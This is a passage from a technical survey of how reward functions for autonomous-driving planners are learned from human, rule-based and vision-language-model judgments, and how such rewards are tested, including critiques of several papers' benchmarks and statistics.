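For each scenario, the researchers steered the model towards 32 end points taken from recorded driving, which gave 32 varied plans. They then sampled pairs of these plans. Automatic checks for collisions and leaving the road settled the easiest pairs, and GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024, judged the rest. It received a front camera image, an overhead picture of each plan and a list of positions and speeds. It could choose either plan or rate them equally good.

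The researchers instructed GPT-4o to answer first and justify its answer afterwards, so the reasoning couldn't guide the answer. In the published example, GPT-4o preferred the plan with more changes of speed and direction and described that plan as responsive to dense traffic, though a passenger might have called it jerky. The researchers don't report how often GPT-4o agreed with people, or how many pairs it judged.

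They collected 50 comparisons for each of 5,000 scenarios, or 250,000 in total, and fitted a neural reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then used the model to pick the best of 16 plans while driving, and as the reward for reinforcement learning. The table gives the results, scored from 0 to 1, on nuPlan, a closed-loop test in which the other road users don't react to the car.

| Driving model | How it chooses a plan | Score |
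| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | Makes one plan | 0.826 |
| Imitation only | Best of 16 by a rule-based score | 0.809 |
| Imitation only | Best of 16 by the learned reward | 0.851 |
| Refined with the rule-based score | Makes one plan | 0.855 |
| Refined with the learned reward | Makes one plan | 0.863 |
| Refined with the learned reward | Best of 16 by the learned reward | 0.875 |

The learned reward did better than the rule-based score in both uses, even though the nuPlan score is a hand-written formula. This is some evidence that the comparisons contained useful information. However, the lead in refinement is small, and the researchers don't report how much results vary between training runs. A planner that used only hand-written rules scored 0.912, but the researchers say its designers had optimised it for this test.

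The score rose to 0.875 after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, but longer training lowered it to 0.846 after 1,500 steps and 0.812 after 2,000, both below the 0.851 that the unrefined model achieved when the same reward model chose its plans. The researchers suspect that the driving model had begun to exploit the reward model, producing unreasonable plans that the reward model rated too highly. They used the test scores to choose the stopping point, so 0.875 is the best of four results and probably slightly overstates the model's performance.

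### Driving style from recordings

Two other projects use the language of preferences but take their reward from recorded driving. The first is TrajHF, a method from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several research institutes. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) present it in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and use it to make a planner more aggressive.

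They first sorted moments when drivers had taken over from an automated car into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". They used these classes to write rules and train models to find other situations where driving style matters. People spot-checked the automatic labels. This process produced 4,489 clips of assertive human driving, containing 78,041 frames.

There is no reward model. A planned trajectory earns more reward the closer it is to what the assertive driver did, with half the weight on the average distance and half on the distance at the end. For each scene, the model produces eight trajectories, and the program turns each reward r into

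advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes trajectories with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning used in much of the recent driving research. For instance, if four trajectories earn rewards of 8, 6, 6 and 4, their advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The method therefore compares the model's own trajectories with one another, but their ranking comes from the rewards.

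This project used human comparisons of trajectories only to test the result. In 199 scenes, five professional annotators chose which of two trajectories better fitted the requested style, without knowing which model had produced each one. They judged the refined model better than or equal to the original in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for a model that had only imitated the same clips. Because the 75% includes ties, we can't tell from it how often the refined model won. A model that won, lost and tied equally often would score 67%.

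The annotators also weren't asked which trajectory showed better driving. In one published scene, the original model stays behind vulnerable road users, while the refined one passes them by moving into the opposite lane, where another vehicle is close by. This fits the request for aggressive driving. But the students in Basu and colleagues' simulator mostly wanted a car that drove more defensively than they did, so a company shouldn't assume that passengers want to be driven assertively.

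Li and colleagues obtained TrajHF's main result, 94.0 out of 100 on a test called NAVSIM, without using any of Li Auto's recordings, which include the clips of assertive driving. The result therefore doesn't show what effect human feedback has.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed *Drive My Way* to match individual drivers instead of one style. They had 30 people fill in a questionnaire and drive 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, then trained a network to turn each person's questionnaire into a list of numbers that matches how that person drives. The driving model receives these numbers and is trained with GRPO, which rewards it for acting as that driver did. The method does not learn from pairs of preferred and rejected trajectories, although Yang and colleagues list it among those that do.

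A second part of the method responds to spoken-style requests such as "I'm late for work". Its reward is a weighted sum of safety, efficiency and comfort, much like the hand-written rewards described earlier. GPT-5 proposes the weights and thresholds for each request, and experts review them. In simulation, the car averaged 7.7 m/s when asked to drive aggressively and 6.2 m/s when asked to drive conservatively. It successfully completed 67% and 72% of routes, respectively. With fixed weights, it completed 71% in both styles but drove at almost the same speed in each. Adjusting the weights thus made the car follow the request, but also made it somewhat less safe or reliable when asked to hurry.

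Ten evaluators then rated how closely the model's driving resembled that of four people, including two it had not trained on. The average ratings were between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for an earlier method. This is good evidence of imitation, but the study didn't measure whether those four people would want to be driven that way.

### How direct preference optimisation works

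Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2023. The derivation starts from the usual goal of the refinement stage, which is to earn a high reward without straying far from the old model. The program should maximise the average of

R(τ) − β ln[π(τ) / π_old(τ)]

over the trajectories τ that the new model produces. Here π(τ) is the probability that the new model gives to a trajectory, π_old(τ) is the probability that the imitation-trained model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for straying. The best possible new model is

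π(τ) = π_old(τ) × exp(R(τ)/β) / Z

A high reward makes a trajectory more likely than it was, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

R(τ) = β ln[π(τ) / π_old(τ)] + β ln Z

Z is usually hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible trajectory. But it is the same for both trajectories in a query, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels out. If W is the preferred trajectory and L the rejected one, the loss is

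loss = −ln P(W)

P(W) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln[π(W) / π_old(W)] − ln[π(L) / π_old(L)])))

The reward hasn't disappeared. It is now the amount by which a trajectory has become more likely, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose the old model gives waiting behind a cyclist a probability of 20% and the narrow pass 40%, and a rater prefers waiting. If training swaps the two probabilities, the formula's predicted chance that the rater chooses waiting rises from 50% to 80% when β is 1, but only to 53% when β is 0.1. To reach 80% with the smaller β, the odds of waiting against passing would have to increase by a factor of about a million, instead of four. A small β therefore lets the comparisons move the model far from its original driving.

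The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, so it also falls when both trajectories become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability drops more. The lost probability then goes to other trajectories that people may never have judged. Adding an imitation loss guards against this.

### Pairs made by a rule

In Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, a formula takes the place of the rater. Their model chooses among 8,192 fixed trajectories, which a program extracted from recorded driving, and gives each a probability. The formula is NAVSIM's standard rule-based driving score:

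score = collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The first two multiply the rest, so a trajectory that leaves the drivable area scores 0 regardless of its other terms.

Shang and colleagues wanted to correct a weakness of imitation. If a human driver brakes hard behind another car, a plan that stops two metres too late is as close to the recording as one that stops two metres too early, but far more dangerous. They first trained the model to produce trajectories that resemble the recording and score well under the formula. Then, for each scene, they sampled 1,024 trajectories from the model and chose two as a pair. The winner had the best combination of similarity to the recording and score. The loser was the trajectory closest to the human one among those that scored below 0.3, so it looked human but broke a rule.

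| Training | NAVSIM score (out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Similarity to the recording only | 82.5 |
| Rule-based score only | 87.2 |
| Both | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO on the best and worst trajectories | 89.3 |
| Both, then DPO on human-looking but unsafe losers | 90.0 |

Choosing harder losers more than doubled the gain from DPO, from 0.5 to 1.2 points. This matches the earlier finding that a comparison with an obvious answer teaches little. But Shang and colleagues used the same formula to pick the winners and grade the result, so the table shows that DPO can teach a model a formula but doesn't show that people would prefer the driving. They acknowledge that the formula can't capture every risk.

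They also ran a closed-loop test on 220 routes in CARLA. The model completed 30.6% of them successfully, and the best of the four older methods completed 30.0%, a difference of about one route. They report no closed-loop result for the model before DPO, so it is unknown how much the pairs contributed. Newer models do much better on this test, with success rates of up to 73.7% in the tables of Yang and colleagues.

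A later paper, *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), labels single trajectories as desirable or undesirable instead of using pairs. Its method, EMPlan, keeps the quarter of a model's trajectories that are closest to the recording and sorts them with two cut-offs on a combined score for rules and similarity. Trajectories between the cut-offs serve as a reference for average quality. This uses more of the available trajectories than one pair per scene does, but relies just as heavily on the formula.

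### Pairs made by a vision-language model

A vision-language model can consider things that a fixed formula doesn't measure. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), most of them at Waymo, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Their driving model produced 12 trajectories for each scenario. Gemini received camera images from the present and the previous four seconds, an overhead picture of each trajectory, the car's speed and its route. Unlike GPT-4o in *Gen-Drive*, Gemini had to reason before it picked a trajectory, by describing the scene, identifying important objects, predicting their movements, listing the risks and recommending an action.

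The chosen trajectory counts as better than each of the other 11, so one choice yields 11 pairs. Together, these pairs carry less information than 11 independent comparisons could, because a single choice among 12 options carries at most 3.6 bits and doesn't rank the 11 rejected trajectories. If Gemini picks the third-best trajectory, two of the 11 pairs are wrong.

The researchers tested the results on scenarios from Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset. They used two metrics: the Rater Feedback Score, which measures how close a trajectory is to those that people had rated, and the average distance from the top-rated trajectory.

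| Refinement | Rater Feedback Score | Distance (m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 |
| DPO on Gemini's pairs | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitating the trajectory that people rated highest | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation and DPO on pairs from human ratings | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation and DPO on Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 |

The full method improved the score by 0.87, or 12%. But 0.55 of that came from imitating the trajectories that people had rated highest, and Gemini's pairs added the other 0.32. Without the human ratings, Gemini's pairs raised the score by only 0.15, and the trajectories moved further from the one people rated highest.

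Xu, Jerfel and colleagues call Gemini's choices a high-quality proxy for human preference, which seems too generous. The trajectories that Gemini picked scored 7.30 on average, compared with 7.23 for the driving model's most likely trajectories. Gemini's picks were also 8% closer to the top-rated trajectory, so they contain some information about what people like, but these results don't show that Gemini can replace a human rater.

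The higher score for Gemini's pairs in the bottom two rows of the table doesn't establish that they are better than human pairs. Gemini supplied 11 pairs per scenario, while the human ratings supplied at most three, and Gemini judged trajectories that the driving model itself had produced. Either difference could explain the higher score. The human pairs did better on distance. A fair test would have people choose among the same 12 trajectories.

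A practical advantage of the method is that it uses Gemini only to prepare the training data, so the car doesn't need to run Gemini on the road.

### Human scores as the reward

Rowe and colleagues got their modest gain by using Waymo's ratings directly as a reward, without comparison pairs or a reward model. Their small vision-language model, Poutine, produced eight trajectories for each of the 479 rated scenarios. They rewarded each trajectory with its Rater Feedback Score, plus a reward for using the correct output format, and updated the model with GRPO. This training took 12 hours on four graphics processors.

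The score can't go below 4. If all eight trajectories stray far enough to get that minimum, their rewards differ at most in format, and the model learns nothing about driving from that scenario.

Poutine, which was trained with human scores as its reward, reached 7.986 on Waymo's hidden test set. AutoVLA, a similar model whose reward was closeness to the recorded trajectory, reached 7.556. Xu and colleagues, who published Waymo's dataset, list other differences between the two models, so the gap doesn't establish that human scores are a better reward than recordings.

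| | Poutine | AutoVLA | HMVLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test score | 7.986 | 7.556 | 7.736 |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | Human ratings | Distance from the recording | No reinforcement learning |
| Driving data | Waymo, CoVLA (Japan) | Waymo, nuPlan, nuScenes | Waymo |

All three models build on the Qwen2.5 family of language models and learned to reason in words before driving. They differ in how their developers wrote the driving explanations in the training data.

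Before training on human ratings, Poutine scored 7.91, which was already 0.35 above AutoVLA's final score and made up most of the final 0.43 gap. The choice of data and text seems to matter more than the ratings. When Rowe and colleagues left out the Japanese driving, the score on the validation scenarios fell from 8.12 to 7.95. Leaving out the written explanations instead lowered it to 7.94. Each drop is about twice the 0.08 that the human ratings added on the test set.

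HMVLM complicates the comparison further, because it beat AutoVLA without any reinforcement learning. Perhaps rewarding closeness to the recording made AutoVLA worse, or perhaps AutoVLA was weaker to begin with. AutoVLA's score before reinforcement learning would help to settle this, but the cleanest experiment would be to refine two copies of one imitation-trained model, one with a reward for closeness to the recording and the other with the Rater Feedback Score. Even then, the second copy would have an advantage when tested on that score, so people should also compare how the two copies drive.

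### What a machine judge saves and what it costs

Among these eight methods, none trains its final model on pairs of trajectories that people compared.

| Method | What judged the trajectories in training | Human contribution besides recorded driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gen-Drive | Rules, then GPT-4o | None |
| TrajHF | Distance from assertive driving | Takeovers and spot checks of labels |
| Drive My Way | Distance from a driver's own actions; a formula with weights from GPT-5 | Questionnaires and expert review of the weights |
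| DriveDPO | Rule-based score and similarity to recordings | None |
| EMPlan | Rule-based score and similarity to recordings | None |
| VL-DPO | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ratings, used for imitation |
| Poutine | Trained raters, through a formula | Ratings of 479 scenarios |
| AutoVLA | Distance from the recording | None |

The two methods that use human judgments of trajectories train on scores rather than comparisons. Elsewhere in the field, for example, DriveCritic trains a vision-language model on human comparisons to judge driving.

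The obvious reason to use machines is to save labour, but how much they save depends on how many people would otherwise answer each query. At six seconds per comparison, roughly what Sun, Zheng and colleagues' annotators needed, one person could answer Gen-Drive's 250,000 queries in about 420 hours, which a company could easily afford. With 24 answers per query, as in Motional's dataset, the work would take about 10,000 hours. University researchers have more reason to use a machine, as do teams that must collect new comparisons every time their model changes.

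The drawback is that a machine's errors tend to repeat. If each human rater independently has a 20% chance of giving a wrong answer, the majority of 25 raters will be right more than 99.9% of the time. Asking a vision-language model 25 times doesn't help if it makes the same mistake every time, and adding scenarios doesn't help if the mistake affects a whole type of situation. Human raters can also share a mistake, such as misjudging speed on video, but a varied group is likely to disagree in some cases, which alerts researchers to the problem.

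Rules have a similar weakness, which is most serious in rare events. DriveDPO chooses its losers from trajectories that are close to the human one but score badly under the formula. However, annotators in the DriveJudge study found about 85% of low-scoring human driving reasonable. Pairs made in such situations would train a model to avoid sensible driving. This problem does not show up in NAVSIM, because the human drivers in its test recordings have perfect scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. But Xu and colleagues point out that a car may have good reason to partly leave the road in an emergency. If a cyclist falls in front of the car and the driver swerves onto the verge, the formula gives the swerve a score of 0.

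Machine judges have attracted interest from industry. Nvidia researchers co-wrote *Gen-Drive*, and Waymo researchers co-wrote *VL-DPO*. Neither paper reports using its method in cars on the road, nor does Li Auto's paper on TrajHF, so these papers are evidence that the companies have investigated the methods, but not that their products use them.

A team can check the judge against people before relying on it. One person can compare 400 pairs in about 40 minutes, which is enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, how often the judge agrees with that person. But a random sample of ordinary traffic will include few or no falling cyclists, so the team would need a separate sample for each kind of rare event. It would also need several raters for each pair.

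## How can one tell whether a learned driving reward is right?

Engineers don't know the true reward for driving. If they did, they would put it in the car and wouldn't need raters. Researchers therefore test learned rewards indirectly. In simulations, they invent a rater with known reward weights and check whether their method recovers those weights. With real people, they hold back some of the raters' answers from training and check whether the learned reward predicts them.

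### Invented weights and real answers

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) uses two measures that require the true weights. Alignment is how closely the learned weights match the true ones in direction, with 1 for a perfect match. Relative reward is the true reward the car collects by following the learned weights, as a share of the most it could collect.

The two can disagree. In the earlier cyclist example, suppose the true weights on clearance and progress are 1 and 1.

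| Learned weights | Alignment | The car's choice | Relative reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | 0.95 | Wait | 100% |
| (1, 2) | 0.95 | Narrow pass | 86% |

The two sets of weights are equally far from the true weights, but only the second makes the car do the wrong thing. Relative reward shows this difference, but only in the scenarios tested.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduces a distance between two rewards that doesn't require training a program on either. But *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out that people learn a reward when they can't write down the true one, so measuring the distance from the true reward is little help in judging accuracy in the real world.

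Raters disagree, which limits how well a learned reward can score when tested on their real answers. In Motional's data, the median rater matched the consensus only 84.1% of the time. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that human approval is used for both training and evaluation, so their failures are correlated. If raters misjudge speed on video, for example, the held-back answers will contain the same mistake as the training answers, however many are collected.

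### A formula that marks down expert drivers

Rule-based scores avoid raters, but they too can be wrong about good driving. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, examined the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), a longer version of the NAVSIM formula that DriveDPO used. With the weights that Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, list, it is

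EPDMS = collision × road × direction × lights × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × comfort + 2 × consistency) / 16

Lane keeping is 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds, and 1 otherwise. Progress is the distance the car covers divided by the distance a rule-based reference planner would cover. Consistency penalises abrupt changes between one plan and the next.

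The drivers in NAVSIM's recordings were trained operators, so a score that matched expert judgment should give them almost full marks. Their averages were 0.92 on the training recordings and 0.90 on the test recordings. On the test recordings, they lost most on progress and lane keeping (0.87 each). Putting the average of each term into the formula gives

0.97 × (5 × 0.87 + 5 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.87 + 2 × 0.98 + 2 × 0.90) / 16 = 0.90

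where 0.97 is the average for traffic lights.

Song and colleagues often found that drivers in the low-scoring scenes had lost points for sensibly moving over to pass a stopped vehicle, which is the weakness of fixed rules described earlier. The weights trade lane keeping against progress at the same rate in every scene. Breaking the lane-keeping rule lowers the score by 2/16, as much as losing 40% of the progress. A car that moves over and makes full progress therefore scores 0.875, less than the 0.906 it would get by staying in its lane and making 70% of the progress, whatever the obstacle is.

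The benchmark's partial fix is not to penalize a plan for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in the same scene. Song and colleagues presumably switched this exemption off, since it would have hidden the drivers' lane-keeping faults. The fix requires a recording of a human driving in that exact scene, and it also excuses a plan that leaves the lane for no good reason.

### DriveCritic's trained judge

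Song and colleagues then built a dataset of 5,730 pairs from such scenes. Each pair matches the recorded human trajectory with one from a large fixed collection. In 3,289 pairs, one trajectory keeps to its lane and the other makes more progress. In the other 2,441, the human trajectory makes less progress than the alternative, and both score perfectly on everything else.

One of the researchers labelled all 1,166 test pairs, after discarding those that were too ambiguous to judge. This researcher preferred the human trajectory in 91.7% of the lane-against-progress pairs but only 60.4% of the progress-only pairs. Nobody measured whether a second person would have agreed.

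The training labels are less reliable than the verified labels. For lane-against-progress pairs, the researchers assumed that the human trajectory was better. GPT-5 labelled the progress-only pairs, using instructions based on the researchers' guidelines. Its answers matched 82% of the verified labels.

The judge is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It receives three camera views, an overhead map of each trajectory, the car's speed and acceleration, and the scores for progress and lane keeping. It first learned to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5 for 1,100 pairs of trajectories. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for choosing the labelled trajectory.

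| Method | Agreement with the test labels |
| --- | --- |
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| The same vision-language model, untrained | 48.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 53.3% |
| GPT-5, without the special instructions | 55.2% |
| Trained image classifier | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |
| Always choosing the human trajectory | 78.2% |

The last row isn't in the paper but follows from the label counts, in which the human trajectory won 912 of the 1,166 pairs. The trained judge is slightly less accurate than a rule that always picks the human trajectory. That rule can't compare two planners, since neither trajectory is human, and it uses information missing from the judge's input, which doesn't identify the human trajectory. But the judge's 76% accuracy could largely reflect an ability to recognise human driving. Its accuracy on the 254 pairs where the human trajectory lost would be more informative.

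EPDMS would do better than its 41.4% on ordinary traffic. The researchers chose pairs on which they expected it to fail, and in every progress-only pair it necessarily scores the faster trajectory higher.

Swapping the order of the two trajectories changed the vision-language model's answer in 18% of pairs. Any team that uses such a model as a judge can run this test without human labels.

### DriveJudge combines a model with rules

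DriveJudge, from Sun and colleagues, keeps the rules but uses a vision-language model to select which ones apply in each scene. The model marks each of seven rules as useful or questionable, and the formula leaves out the questionable ones. If the car moves over to pass a stopped lorry and the model marks the lane-keeping rule as questionable, leaving the lane doesn't lower the car's score.

The researchers derived the training labels from people's judgments of recorded driving. If a rule gave a low mark to driving that annotators called reasonable, the researchers labelled that rule irrelevant in the scene. They then used reinforcement learning on DriveCritic's pairs, rewarding the model when the resulting scores ranked the preferred trajectory higher.

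DriveJudge was tested on 862 of DriveCritic's test pairs, after 304 were removed as ambiguous. It agreed with 82.8% of the labels, compared with 76.3% for DriveCritic and 56.5% for EPDMS. It also clearly beat the rule of always choosing the human trajectory, which would agree with 70.5%.

However, the filter seems to have made the test easier for DriveJudge. The human trajectory won 912 pairs before the filter and 608 after it, so it had won all 304 removed pairs. It had also won exactly 304 progress-only pairs, which are most likely the same ones. EPDMS's results fit this explanation, since it was right on about 483 pairs before the filter and 487 after it, even though the test had shrunk by a quarter.

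If so, the faster trajectory is the right answer in every progress-only pair that remains. DriveJudge is well suited to these pairs because, when it applies the same rules to both trajectories, it can rank the faster one higher or score them equally, but it can't rank the slower one higher. The 82.8% is therefore little evidence that DriveJudge ranks trajectories correctly when a driver is right to hang back, for example behind a cyclist.

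A second test doesn't have this problem, because it uses people's judgments of single recordings. It contains 1,083 two-second windows of human driving, 23.3% of which annotators had called unreasonable. Given one reasonable and one unreasonable window, DriveJudge scored the reasonable one higher 79% of the time, and EPDMS did so 58% of the time. (The windows came from driving that EPDMS had rated poorly, which puts EPDMS at a disadvantage.)

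The design is also risky because the model can switch off any rule, including the one against collisions. When that rule is off, a trajectory that hits someone loses nothing under it. Keeping the collision rule permanently on would be safer. Sun and colleagues have not yet tested DriveJudge in closed loop or used it to train a car.

### Checks that don't need the true reward

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for driving rewards. They developed the checks for hand-written rewards but suggest using them as a partial test of learned ones, which they warn against trusting blindly in a car.

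| Check | Sign of trouble |
| --- | --- |
| Shaping | The reward pays for habits, such as staying near the lane centre, instead of outcomes |
| Order of preference | It ranks two trajectories the opposite way from almost everyone |
| Risk tolerance | It accepts more crashes than people do |
| Loopholes | A trained car earns reward by driving badly, for example by circling to collect progress again and again |
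| Missing outcomes | No term measures something that people care about |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same harm, such as collisions and repair costs |
| Trial and error | The designers adjusted the reward until one particular program drove well |
| Incomplete description | A publication leaves out details such as when a trip ends |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing any of the other four is a warning. *AXE* (2026), a report on an entry in a closed-loop driving challenge, gives an example of a missing outcome. The planner's training labels leave out the state of traffic lights, so the planner can run a red light.

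The checks on preference and risk can be worked through with a made-up reward that pays 1 point per kilometre and takes off 20 for a crash. On a 10 km trip, the totals are

- 10 for arriving safely
- 0 for never leaving the parking space
- 5 − 20 = −15 for crashing halfway

The order is right, so this reward passes a check that seven of the nine published rewards failed. The next step is to find the probability p of arriving safely at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

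0 = p × 10 + (1 − p) × (−15)

This gives p = 0.6. The reward favours driving even if almost 40% of trips end in a crash. Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance:

kilometres per crash = [p / (1 − p) + 0.5] × trip length

Here the distance is (1.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 20 km. For a reward this simple, the distance is the crash penalty divided by the points per kilometre. Requiring a million kilometres between crashes would take a penalty of a million points.

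A program can't learn such a penalty from ordinary comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 20 points means raters would choose the crash about once in 500 million answers, so no realistic number of answers could distinguish a penalty of 20 from a penalty of a million. Raters would have to compare small risks of crashing instead of certain crashes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a way to score a reward on this kind of answer, by comparing a person's ranking of whole distributions of trajectories with the ranking the reward produces.

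Alternatively, engineers could set the crash penalty themselves and learn only the other weights. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020.

### When a planner searches for the reward's mistakes

A reward can pass all these tests on the trajectories that people have seen and still fail once a planner optimises it. The planner searches for the trajectory with the highest estimated reward, but an estimate may be high because the driving is good or because it is wrong. A more thorough search finds more trajectories whose reward is overestimated, a problem called over-optimisation.

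Some overrating happens even when no candidate trajectory is unusual. Suppose that all candidates are equally good and the reward's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 1. The planner will overrate the trajectory it picks by about 1.8 on average if it has 16 candidates, and by about 3.2 if it has 1,000. The errors are usually larger for trajectories unlike any in the training data, so a wide search tends to select those trajectories.

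Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, using scorers, which are neural networks trained to predict a rule-based score such as EPDMS from camera images. They could compute the real EPDMS afterwards and see when a scorer had rated a trajectory too highly.

The search starts from the planner's own trajectory. It tries 64 random variations of the steering and acceleration, keeps the eight that score best, and generates new variations around those. It repeats this between five and 100 times. The table shows the results for a planner called DrivoR with a scorer from another planner, GTRS-A.

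| How the final trajectory was chosen | EPDMS (out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| DrivoR alone | 54.6 |
| GTRS-A's scorer picks from DrivoR's candidates | 38.2 |
| Search with GTRS-A's scorer | 24.7 |
| The same search with safeguards | 54.2 |
| Search with DrivoR's scorer | 56.3 |

GTRS-A's scorer had learned from a fixed collection of trajectories. When it chose among candidates from a planner that uses the same collection, the result was almost as good as the planner's own choice (40.3 versus 40.9). A test on familiar trajectories would therefore have missed the problem. DrivoR's scorer had learned from trajectories that a planner generated freely, which probably explains why it held up better.

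The safeguards stop the search when the scorer's confidence falls, and accept the new trajectory only if DrivoR's own scorer also rates it higher. They prevented nearly all the damage but did not improve the result. Even with the better scorer, searching for too long lowered the result for one planner. All these scorers learned from a formula that can label any number of trajectories, so a reward fitted to a few thousand human answers would probably have larger gaps.

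Training can also exploit flaws in a reward. *Gen-Drive*'s results, for example, got worse after its first 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. In *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026), a training stage that stressed progress raised the progress score from 81.7 to 88.8, but the car crashed more and its overall score fell from 87.8 to 85.7. A second stage that stressed safety raised the overall score to 91.8. *CaRL* (2025) reports that processing four times as much data per update made results much worse with a complicated driving reward but much better with a simpler one.

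McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) suggest in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a finished reward can also be tested by training a new program on it from scratch. Researchers often judge a reward by the program that learned alongside it, but that program may never have tried the behaviour that the reward scores too highly. In simple simulated tasks, some rewards that had looked fine failed when used to train a new program. The test would also be feasible in a driving simulator.

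### Why ordinary agreement says little about rare events

The situations in Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving, so a random sample of 10,000 comparisons would include about three of them. If the reward misranked all three, its overall agreement would fall by only 0.03 percentage points, which is too small to notice. Motional's fitted rewards also did well overall but ranked hitting a pedestrian and hitting a vehicle in the wrong order.

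Rare events need separate test sets, and these have to be large, unlike the Ethical Decision Head's 40 scenarios. To be 95% confident that a reward is wrong on fewer than 1% of pairs with a falling cyclist, a team needs to test it on about 300 such pairs without a single error. The team needs another 300 pairs for debris, and the same number for each other kind of rare event. It also has to include some trajectories found by searching for those the reward rates highest, because the planner will do the same search.

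One check that takes less work is to alter a scene and see whether the reward changes in the right direction. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* altered inputs in this way and found that learned rewards sometimes work in surprising ways. For driving, a team could move a trajectory half a metre closer to a fallen cyclist. If the reward rises, the team can tell that something is wrong without asking a rater.

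### What closed-loop tests add

A reward can rank single plans well and still produce bad driving, because a car carries out only the start of each plan before making a new one. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen in *Beyond the Benchmark*. They adapted a planner to a new vehicle by imitation, then refined it by reinforcement learning with an extended form of EPDMS as the reward. They tested it in 90 four-second simulated events. They chose half of these events because the original planner had failed on them in open-loop tests.

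| Training | Open-loop score | Success in closed loop | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Reward for the whole plan | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Reward for what the car then does | 0.763 | 94.4% | 2.6% |

The second row has the best open-loop score and the worst driving. After that training, each plan began about 0.7 m/s faster than the car was going. A faster start barely affects the formula's score, which changed by less than 0.001 when the researchers made the start of human trajectories 1 m/s faster. But the car made a new plan every 0.53 seconds and sped up a little each time. The third row applies the same formula to the driving that results from repeated planning.

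The fall from 84.4% to 78.1% is about six of the 90 events, averaged over three training runs. When the researchers repeated the experiment on NAVSIM, the same reward slightly improved success. So rewarding whole plans doesn't always do harm, but one can't tell from an open-loop score when it does.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests rank planners fairly similarly. Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared eight planners on NAVSIM's original score and on Bench2Drive, the closed-loop, 220-route CARLA test used for DriveDPO. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. The planner with the best collision score on NAVSIM ranked third overall on that test but fifth on Bench2Drive, apparently because it drove too cautiously. Eight planners is a small sample, and a correlation between overall scores is weak evidence of how planners behave in emergencies. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), extra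 training greatly improved one planner's open-loop results but reduced its collision rate in staged dangerous scenarios only from 66.7% to 65.2%.

Average scores can also hide crashes in closed-loop tests. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) describes a way of choosing trajectories that raised the average score in one simulator while collisions rose slightly. A closed-loop test may also be too easy if the traffic rarely forces the car to react. In *Driving on Memory* (2026), a planner without cameras scored 32.2% on such a test, not far below the 36.4% of a similar planner with cameras.

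The closed-loop score is itself a hand-written formula. Bench2Drive multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each fault: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and, in one version of the rules, 0.7 for driving too slowly. Under that version, a car that finishes the route with two penalties for slow driving scores 0.49, lower than the 0.50 for a car that finishes after hitting a pedestrian. This score would fail Knox and colleagues' check on the order of preference, so a team that relies on it should also report collisions separately and have people watch the drives.
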